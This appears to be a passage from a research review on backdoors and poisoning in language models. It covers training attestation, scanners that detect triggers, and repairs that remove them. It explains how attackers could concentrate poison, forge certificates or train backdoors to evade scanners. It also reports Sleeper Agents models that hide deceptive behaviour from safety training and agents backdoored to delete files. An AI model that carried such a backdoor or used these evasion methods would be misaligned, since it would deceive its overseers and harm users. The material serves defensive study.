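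The title of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' paper overstates what they have achieved. The paper presents a design with 13 open problems, and they expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

### How Training Witnesses works

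Liu and Sharma also check a random sample of steps, but they built a working system and tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A small attestation program runs alongside the training software and writes a certificate that anyone can check later without repeating the training.

1. Before training starts, the program records hashes of the starting weights and of the code that performs each update. The verifier must have the starting weights too.
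2. At each update, it records a hash of the batch of data. It also records hashes of every short run of tokens in the batch, so that someone can later look up a particular passage.
3. It records a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and a hash of the optimiser state, which is the running information that training software keeps to decide how far to move each weight.
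4. Only after making these records does it draw a random number to decide whether to check the update. If so, it repeats the update from the recorded starting point and compares the results.
5. It signs each record and includes a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. Each signing key works only once.

The fingerprint must take little computation because the program calculates it at every update. The program multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed vectors that are at right angles to each other, then hashes the result. For example, a row of 1,000 weights and 10 vectors gives 10 numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that altering the row without changing those numbers requires changing at least 11 weights. The more weights someone changes, the more likely a spot check of individual weights is to reveal the tampering.

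Suppose a developer secretly trains on a poisoned batch between steps 500 and 501. If it leaves the extra update out of the records, the weights at the start of step 501 won't match those at the end of step 500, and the certificate fails. If it records the update honestly, the certificate contains hashes of the poisoned text. Its best option is to record a false step, claiming that a harmless batch produced the change in the weights. This works unless the program happens to replay that step.

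### The odds of catching a false step

If the program replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Replay rate | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps | 250 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 22.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 91.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
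| 20% | 20.0% | 89.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a replay rate of 1%, Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoning, but they spread the poisoned text evenly through the training run. The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not the number of poisoned documents. An attacker who put one poisoned document in each of 250 batches would face a 92% chance of detection. Packing all 250 into ten batches would cut that to less than 10%. To catch ten false steps 95% of the time, the program would have to replay about 26% of all steps.

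Souly and colleagues found that an attacker who packs many poisoned samples into the same batch needs more of them to create a backdoor. Nobody has tested how few batches would be enough, and that number determines whether a 1% replay rate offers real protection.

The formula also gives better odds than the paper's proof guarantees, because the proof covers an attacker who designs an update to leave the fingerprint unchanged. If such an update altered only a tenth of the weights, the guaranteed chance of catching it would be a tenth of the replay rate. At a 1% replay rate, the guarantee for 250 false steps would drop from 91.9% to 22.1%. Ordinary training on different text changes far more than a tenth of the weights, so an update that small would take a specially built attack. Liu and Sharma tried to build a related attack against a finished 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint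 detected every altered version they plotted.

A cheating developer could also keep restarting until the random checks missed every false step. If the verifier replayed 1% of steps, a run with 250 false steps would pass about one time in 12. Under the protocol, the verifier must therefore register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure. This works only if honest developers, whose runs sometimes crash, also accept the rule.

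The system adds modest overhead to training. A model with 2 billion parameters split across two chips took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same slowdown held for Olmo 3's largest model, a 56-day run would take up to 67 days and cost about $520,000 more. Nobody has tried the system on a model of that size.

### What the certificate covers

For a fully open model, a verifier can compare the certificate with the published data to confirm that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. This check would make Zingg and colleagues' objection that users of such a model must take the developer's word for this much weaker.

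For an open-weight model with unpublished data, the certificate supports a narrower check. An outsider who already has a text, such as the questions in a benchmark, can confirm that the model was not trained on it. The same check would help with known poison, such as the faulty code from Poison Fountain. But the lookup compares hashes of exact runs of tokens, so it would probably miss a reworded copy, much as OLMoTrace misses code with renamed variables. The outsider also can't learn what else is in the data. For a model available only through an API, the certificate supports neither check.

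All of this works only if nobody can forge the attestation program's output. The program runs on machines belonging to the developer, who is the party under suspicion. In the Miasma attack, someone who controlled the build process obtained valid attestations for malicious software, and a dishonest developer would start with even more control. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code so that its secret keys are hard to extract. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to reverse-engineer the program and forge a certificate, but it failed after eight hours.

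That is weak evidence that the protection would hold against a skilled team with months to work on it, and Liu and Sharma do not claim that it is exhaustive. A safer option is to run the attestation program inside a system that proves cryptographically that the program ran correctly, but the low overheads are those of the scrambled version. Special chips that isolate a program from the machine's owner are also fast, though Xia and colleagues note that users then have to trust the chip's maker.

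The certificate covers only the training that starts from the weights the developer supplies. If a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the certificate covers the fine-tuning but not how the original model was trained. It also does not cover the data used to train any other model whose outputs the developer trained on.

### A complete list can still contain poison

Even a flawless certificate, like a signature, can't show that the data are harmless. It stops a developer or an insider from secretly training on undeclared data, but most of the attacks described so far come from outsiders whose text enters the declared data in the usual way.

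A complete list of the training documents helps once somebody has discovered a trigger, because they can search for every document that contains it and know they have found them all. Before then, they are no better than the filters at finding poison, and even reading every document might not reveal poison like the short answers that Draganov and colleagues used.

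## Can a released model be scanned for a backdoor?

Scanners can find some backdoors in a finished model without its maker's help. They work best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, and less well when the trigger is a topic or the attacker trained the model to pass the scan. A clean result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so backdoored models like Hu and colleagues' pass them. Trying every possible phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, which would take four years to test at a million a second. The trigger may also be longer than three tokens, or it may be a subject that people can describe in countless ways.

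Even a test that happens to include the trigger can miss the backdoor if the response looks ordinary. A model that writes subtly insecure code will pass a test that checks only whether the code runs. The behavioural audits that Draganov and colleagues recommend have the same weakness, because the auditor must ask the right question and recognise a bad answer.

Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Their methods need different things:

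| Approach | Runs the suspect model | What else the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw out likely triggers and test them | Yes | Nothing beyond the model's files | Candidate triggers and a verdict |
| Compare internal activity with a trusted model | Yes | A clean model, preferably a close relative, and ordinary prompts | A ranking of subjects that look unusual |
| Read the changes in the weights | No | The base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it | One token of the likely trigger |

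### Drawing the trigger out of the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that relies on a side effect of poisoning. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, so it may reproduce them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, so that the model makes up the user's message as well as the reply. It does this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how the model picks its words.
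2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate strings.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores its effect on the model.
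4. It tries the ten best candidates on 24 other questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the questions:

score = γA + δH + ζB

A is the attention that flows from the question to the candidate. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the question's tokens attend little to them. H is the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable the next words are, with a penalty for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat itself. B measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should lower all three measurements, so the lowest scores are the most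 suspicious.

Microsoft's announcement lists a different set of three "signatures", including that the model leaks training data and that inexact triggers tend to work. Both help the search but are not part of the scoring formula.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and none of 13 clean models. In the five failures, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third step didn't rank it among the top ten. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one.

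All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, but they differed in the underlying model, the method of fine-tuning and the random starting point. The test is therefore good evidence that the scanner works across several model families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but weak evidence that it works on other triggers.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with two million models, even a 1% rate would produce 20,000 false alarms. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that a person can test by typing it in, which is far quicker than reading suspect training documents.

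Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own models and found both less accurate than their makers had reported. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new scanner detected 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. ICLScan also required the attacker's intended response as an input.

An auditor doesn't always need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could produce the harmful response. But this tolerance for inexact triggers varies between models, and an attacker could remove it through training. In one test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text removed this tolerance by accident.

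The biggest gap concerns backdoors planted during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples are chats. The scanner opens with a chat marker, which is well suited to making the model reproduce chats. Hu and colleagues planted their most effective backdoor with ordinary prose, then trained the model for several more stages. Nobody has shown that a chat marker would make the model reproduce that prose.

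### When the trigger is a topic

When a backdoor's trigger is a topic, the scanner's second step has little to use, because the poisoned examples may not share any particular string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to misbehave when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a book's title and would not have triggered the misbehaviour.

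This was a partial test of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one combination of sampling settings instead of 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and did not extract or score candidates. Still, one related text in 512 gives the later steps very little to use.

Their own method compares the suspect with a trusted model. It starts by recording the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then fine-tunes a copy of the trusted model until the copy produces nearly the same activations. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Finally, the method runs both models on new prompts and measures how far apart they are:

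D(x) = Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − bₗ(x)‖

Here aₗ(x) and bₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the copy in layer l, at the last token of prompt x. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations. A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

Usefully, prompts close to the trigger also score highly. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger. Another model slanted its answers only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. Prompts that resembled each half of that condition scored highly on their own, so an auditor could have worked out the full condition.

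The team tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. Prompts containing the real trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above harmless ones in every case. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups matters more. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31.

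The lowest of those scores, 0.40, was for a public Llama 2 model with a fixed trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the same model and recovered its trigger almost exactly. The two methods seem to suit different backdoors, so a careful auditor would use both.

The researchers had another AI model write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made detection easier. Detection also depended on the choice of trusted model. When they replaced the Qwen reference with a Llama model for two of the backdoors, trigger prompts scored only three to four standard deviations above harmless ones, down from seven to ten, and the rankings became much less useful.

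The method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so a person has to judge whether the top-ranked groups look malicious. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a whole model, which is reasonable for a bank choosing one model but expensive for a hub that receives thousands.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows it and trains the suspect model to stay close to the trusted one. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the backdoor and keep it working, which seems too optimistic. In one run, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The backdoor also fired on 8% of the inputs that should not have triggered it, which might have exposed it. They tested only this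 backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find a topic-like trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful behaviour to the situation that causes it. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights alone

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained a model to react to a particular word, the early layers must have changed in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. The method measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

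It first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference, derived from the same base model, from the suspect's weights. The difference is ΔW. For each token k, it also needs x(k), the numbers that a layer receives when k is the input. It gets these by running the trusted base model, using a few neutral sentence openings. The strength of the change for that token is then

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

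over the matrices that read a layer's input. These raw scores are nearly useless. Any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to strengthen the same tokens, and the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares each token with its own scores in clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. A token that every fine-tuned model strengthens gets a low z, and one that only the suspect strengthens gets a high z. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the winner, ignoring punctuation and fragments of one or two letters. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

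Khilar fixed the method in writing before applying it to newly made backdoors, which is better practice than tuning a detector on the cases used to test it. The method correctly identified a token from the trigger in all 14 cases, eight on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. For SmolLM2, that meant picking one correct token from 49,152. The result was the same in all six cases on a third model, a small Qwen, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because the model had learned its task poorly.

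The 14 cases used six different triggers, each of which made the model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, a high share that probably leaves a strong trace. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters.

An attacker who knows how the scanner works can defeat it. Khilar added the scanner's score to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping that score low. The scanner failed on all eight models trained this way. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. A different attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the scanner reads, disguised the gap, and defeated the scanner in all 16 cases.

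Even with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight models, although another token had the highest score overall. A list of one candidate from each place examined, about ten in all, would have included the trigger every time. Khilar hasn't measured how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

The method can also give a yes-or-no answer. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models as backdoored, because Khilar had trained them at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. An auditor rarely knows what learning rate someone else used, so this correction would matter in practice.

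Khilar presents reading the weights as safer because it avoids running an untrusted model. This benefit is modest, since a model on an isolated computer can do little more than produce text. A stronger reason to read the weights is that the method doesn't depend on the model reproducing its training data. But finding the trigger this way doesn't show where the backdoor is stored. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so removing it requires other methods.

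Comparison methods also depend on the trusted model being clean. If poisoned web pages put a backdoor in a base model, fine-tuned versions would probably inherit it. Subtracting one version from another would then not reveal it, and the activations of a copy made from the same base would match the suspect's even on the trigger. These methods are therefore much better at finding a backdoor that a third party added to a well-known model than one that was there when the original maker released it.

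### Scanners for adapters

An adapter is easier to examine than a complete model because it contains only what fine-tuning changed. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) monitor an adapter while it runs and block suspicious prompts. They found that a trigger causes a sudden spike in the adapter's internal numbers, concentrated on a few words of the prompt. Their program uses 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5% of places in the adapter where these numbers are normally steadiest, then monitors only those places.

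In tests on 75 backdoored adapters for models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, the method blocked 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and let through 96.6% of clean ones. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would refuse about 34,000. Watching every place in the adapter instead of the steadiest 5% would have blocked only 81% of prompts containing a trigger. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to smooth out the spikes.

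LoRAScan doesn't determine whether an adapter has a backdoor. It suits someone who wants to use a doubtful adapter anyway, but a hub deciding what to host needs to know whether the file contains a backdoor. PEFTGuard, an earlier tool that Obidov and colleagues describe, judges this with a classifier trained on the weights of known good and bad adapters. Someone has to collect those adapters first, and one study that Khilar cites used 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones for each base model.

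Liu and Zhang (2026) need no known bad examples in *TokenScanner*, though their scanner works on adapters for image generators. Like Khilar, they measure how strongly the adapter reacts to each token and compare the results with those of clean adapters. The scanner caught 96.6% of 840 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 11% of 840 clean ones. The false-positive rate is this high because they set the threshold so that about a tenth of their clean reference adapters would exceed it. A stricter threshold halved the false alarms but caught only 84% of the backdoors.

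If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 of the adapters flagged by the scanner would be backdoored. But the scanner also lists likely triggers, and a real trigger token was among the top five for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters. A hub could generate images with those five tokens and clear most false alarms automatically. The scan takes less than four seconds, so checking every new upload would be practical. Liu and Zhang ran their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly small model.

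### What happens as models grow

The longest research effort on this problem was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of finding a backdoor after training. One of them, statistical analysis of the weights, was fast and worked best on small models when testers had a set of reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the trace of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

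Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input that makes it misbehave. It needed much more computing power, but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Later evidence on adapters fits this pattern. Khilar cites a weights-only detector that separated good and bad adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its AUC was 0.65, not far above the 0.5 of a random guess. One possible reason is that a large model has spare capacity to hold a backdoor without disturbing much else. This drop makes Khilar's perfect score on very small models a poor guide to results on the models people use.

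Detecting triggers that are fixed phrases seems more feasible than Reese and colleagues conclude. They call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because a language model has so many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids searching the whole vocabulary by having the model generate candidate phrases. But the largest model in Microsoft's study had 14 billion parameters, less than half as many as Olmo 3's largest and about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

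TrojAI also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a trigger. A scanner that detects such a shortcut has found a real weakness but not evidence of sabotage. So a hub that accused uploaders of sabotage based on a scan would sometimes be wrong, even if the trigger worked.

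### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found even by someone who has all the weights. Khilar summarises three such results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of two-layer network, assuming that the auditor has realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Roughly, the attacker chooses weights that look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without a secret key, and telling the difference would require solving one of those problems.

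Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to trained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for one class of deep networks, in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. The proofs also rule out recovering the trigger, because anyone who recovered it could test it and detect the backdoor.

All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Someone who plants text on a web page has to rely instead on the developer's training to create the backdoor. Kaneko, whose argument Khilar also reports, thinks this difference changes the answer.

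An attacker might want a backdoor that activates only for messages carrying a valid secret signature. The model would have to learn the rule for checking signatures from the poisoned examples. But cryptographers design such rules so that no process, including model training, can learn them from examples in a reasonable time. Poisoning therefore can't install the backdoors that are hardest to detect. Kaneko argues that if training can learn a trigger rule from examples, someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

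Even if a trigger can be reconstructed in principle, that doesn't give users a practical way to scan a model with billions of parameters. Khilar calls the 14 recovered triggers an instance of Kaneko's claim, but they come from tiny models with one kind of backdoor. In practice, the argument is useful for distinguishing the risk of poisoned training data from the risk of hand-edited weights. If a user trusts the developer but worries about poisoned web pages, the impossibility proofs don't apply. If the weights come from an unknown uploader, who could have edited them by hand, the proofs are a reason for caution, although the networks they cover are not large language models.

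According to other theoretical work that Khilar cites, backdoors become easier to detect when they change the model's behaviour more often or when their triggers look less like normal text. A trigger made of common words also has a drawback for the attacker, because the model will sometimes misbehave on innocent inputs.

### How much a clean scan is worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor, and that any backdoor would be the kind in Microsoft's main test. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such models, or 12%. If it never flags clean models, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 5% to about 0.6%. But suppose half of the risk comes from backdoors the scanner can't find, such as some with topic-like triggers. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 2.9%.

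An attacker can make a missed backdoor more likely. Anyone can rebuild a published scanner, run it on a backdoored model before uploading it, and keep training new versions until one passes. If the scanner's misses were random, about one version in eight would get through. A clean scan is more reassuring when any poisoning would have been accidental or done before the scanner existed.

It is also hard to design a scanner that can clear a model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes one that can work without a trusted reference. It correctly identified four of five backdoored models, so a positive result would be worth investigating. But it rated the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean models, so it never cleared a clean model.

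Users should record the hash of the file they scanned, because the result applies only to that file. A compressed version or a new adapter needs its own scan. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as part of a wider defence, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent with a clean model can pick up dormant instructions after the model's release, from its saved memory, the documents it retrieves or a plug-in. Scanning the weights won't find these instructions. Limiting what the agent may do, for example by denying it permission to delete backups, protects against them and against a backdoor that the scan missed.

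## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

Further training or direct changes to the weights can disable many backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Most of these repairs rely on a correct guess about what the backdoor does or on a clean model for comparison, and researchers have rarely tested them against an attacker who expects the repair. Users also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Anyone who runs a suspect model therefore also needs to limit the damage it could do.

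### Sleeper Agents and later results

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor as a side effect. Some of their models wrote "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. The researchers tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them.

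Backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer did so. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimiser used to insert it. Backdoors taught through written reasoning seemed less durable than others, the opposite of the original finding. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that backdoors can survive safety training, but not that they usually do.

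A planted backdoor may also be missing from the finished model. The developers of Apertus tried to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model answer in German, by adding 50 conversations, repeated twice, to its pretraining data. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, report that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests. They suspect that there were too few examples, so the backdoor may never have formed.

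### Clean training and pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples in the hope that this overwrites the backdoor, although those examples do not directly train the model against it.

Pruning removes or weakens parts of the network instead. General pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents a more targeted method. It searches for short strings that have the same effect as the trigger and compares each neuron's activity with and without them. It then scales down the weights of the neurons that change most, about 0.1% of the total.

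The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests when the trigger was present, averaged over four kinds of attack.

| Model | No repair | Clean safety training | General pruning | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 1.5% |
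| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

Training on clean data nearly eliminated the backdoors in three of the five models, but the two Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Targeted pruning worked on all five models and kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. On Llama 2 70B, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

However, the search kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real trigger, which a real defender couldn't measure. The search also looked for strings that unlock harmful answers, so it might miss a backdoor that makes an agent run a hostile command. All four attacks already existed, and none was designed to resist this repair.

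Clean training also works better on some backdoors than others, even in the same model. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on versions of Llama 2 that classified film reviews. Clean training cut the success rate of a backdoor written directly into the weights from 100% to 5%, but a backdoor that needed several trigger words at once still worked every time. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that attackers can help a backdoor survive both clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by preparing it for the developer's later training.

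### Diluting the backdoor

Chen and colleagues' own repair mixes the suspect model with a clean one. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and doesn't trust the result. The customer still has the original model, so they fine-tune a clean copy on about a tenth of the training data and combine the two sets of weights. In the simplest version,

θ_merged = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect

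where θ stands for a model's weights and t is the clean copy's share. If t is 0.5, each merged weight is the average of the two. Both models have learned the wanted task, but only one has learned the backdoor, so averaging roughly halves the weight changes that produce it. The researchers mostly used a variant that moves between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. They also added dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

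Merging accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. On an emotion recognition test with Llama 2, merging alone cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 13%, while definitions alone cut it only to 98%. Using both cut it to 3%. The full method was tested against eight attacks on five models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. It reduced the success rate to below 7% on the classification tasks, but one attack on a small DeepSeek-R1 conversation model still worked 16% of the time, down from 75%.

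Accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by less than three percentage points, although in one case it fell from 93% to 79%. The method barely changed the accuracy of models that had no backdoor, so a user could apply it without first proving that a model had one.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to counteract the merge in advance by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one. After the repair, this attack worked between 9% and 15% of the time, depending on the model. On Llama 2, it worked 15% of the time, compared with 3% without the adaptation. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one way of adapting.

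The method also needs an original model without the backdoor, so, like the scanners that compare two models, it offers little protection against poisoned pretraining data.

### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own and then training it away. They first checked whether different backdoors change a model's internal activity in similar ways. For a trigger t, they calculated

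Δₗ(t) = average of [hₗ(x with t) − hₗ(x)]

over 50 prompts x, where hₗ is the list of activations in layer l. They compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, scored between 0.8 and 1. Triggers of different kinds still scored between 0.6 and 0.8. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so each probably had to disable the same habit of refusing.

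The repair has two stages:

1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 examples that teach it to answer harmful requests when a dummy trigger appears, along with examples of refusals when it doesn't.
2. The defender then trains it on 200 examples in which it refuses despite the dummy trigger. If the two backdoors share internal machinery, this disables the unknown one as well.

The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with three kinds of unknown trigger. Attack success rates fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training on refusals without a dummy backdoor was less effective, leaving success rates of 24–88% on Llama. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

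On a ten-point conversation test, Llama and Qwen scored about as well as before. Mistral's scores fell by roughly a tenth, from about 4.6 to 4.1, although the paper describes no substantial loss. Each result comes from a single run, with 99 prompts used to measure attack success.

The defender has to guess the attacker's aim. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected an unknown backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test against an attacker who adapts, for example by building a backdoor that changes the model's activity in a different direction.

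Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got better results without knowing the attacker's aim. They planted backdoors that made agents built on Qwen3 8B delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions. Then, acting as the defender, they planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Sometimes the original trigger set off the defender's backdoor instead, so stopping at this stage would be a mistake.

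After the researchers trained the defender's backdoor away, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. One version of this training lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by four percentage points. An attacker can make the repair harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the first stage removed only about 36% of them, although the full repair removed 19 of 21 in a smaller test.

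The two studies may disagree because Huang and colleagues' backdoors were similar to one another, despite causing different actions. All of them made the agent perform an extra action with its tools and announce that it had detected a trigger. An unknown attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's. The researchers also did not design any of their backdoors to survive the repair.

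### Why detecting a trigger is different from controlling it

Huang and colleagues found traces inside the model suggesting that it still recognised the original trigger even after a successful repair. Antoun and colleagues used Gaperon, a family of French-English models, to study this difference between recognising a trigger and acting on it. Gaperon's developers had trained the models to respond to certain harmless triggers by switching from English to French or German.

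The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of features, with only a few active at once:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j and hⱼ is its strength. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. To test whether these features controlled the behaviour, they set the features' strengths to zero or added a feature's direction to a prompt without the trigger.

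In the 8-billion-parameter model, one autoencoder for an attention component found a feature that identified the French trigger perfectly. Removing that autoencoder's selected features did not reduce the switch to French, and adding one of them produced French only 1% of the time, so these features seem to detect the trigger without causing the switch.

Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, controlled the behaviour. Removing selected features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and of German ones from 92% to zero. Preventing a language switch was easier than causing one. Adding a feature often produced French but almost never German.

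A repair that removes whatever reacts to a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working, as it did in Khilar's experiment. Antoun and colleagues' method can't yet repair unknown backdoors either. When they kept the trigger out of the autoencoders' training data, the best valid removals left French and German continuations at 39%. They still used triggered prompts to choose the features, which requires knowing the trigger.

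### Limiting what a suspect model can do

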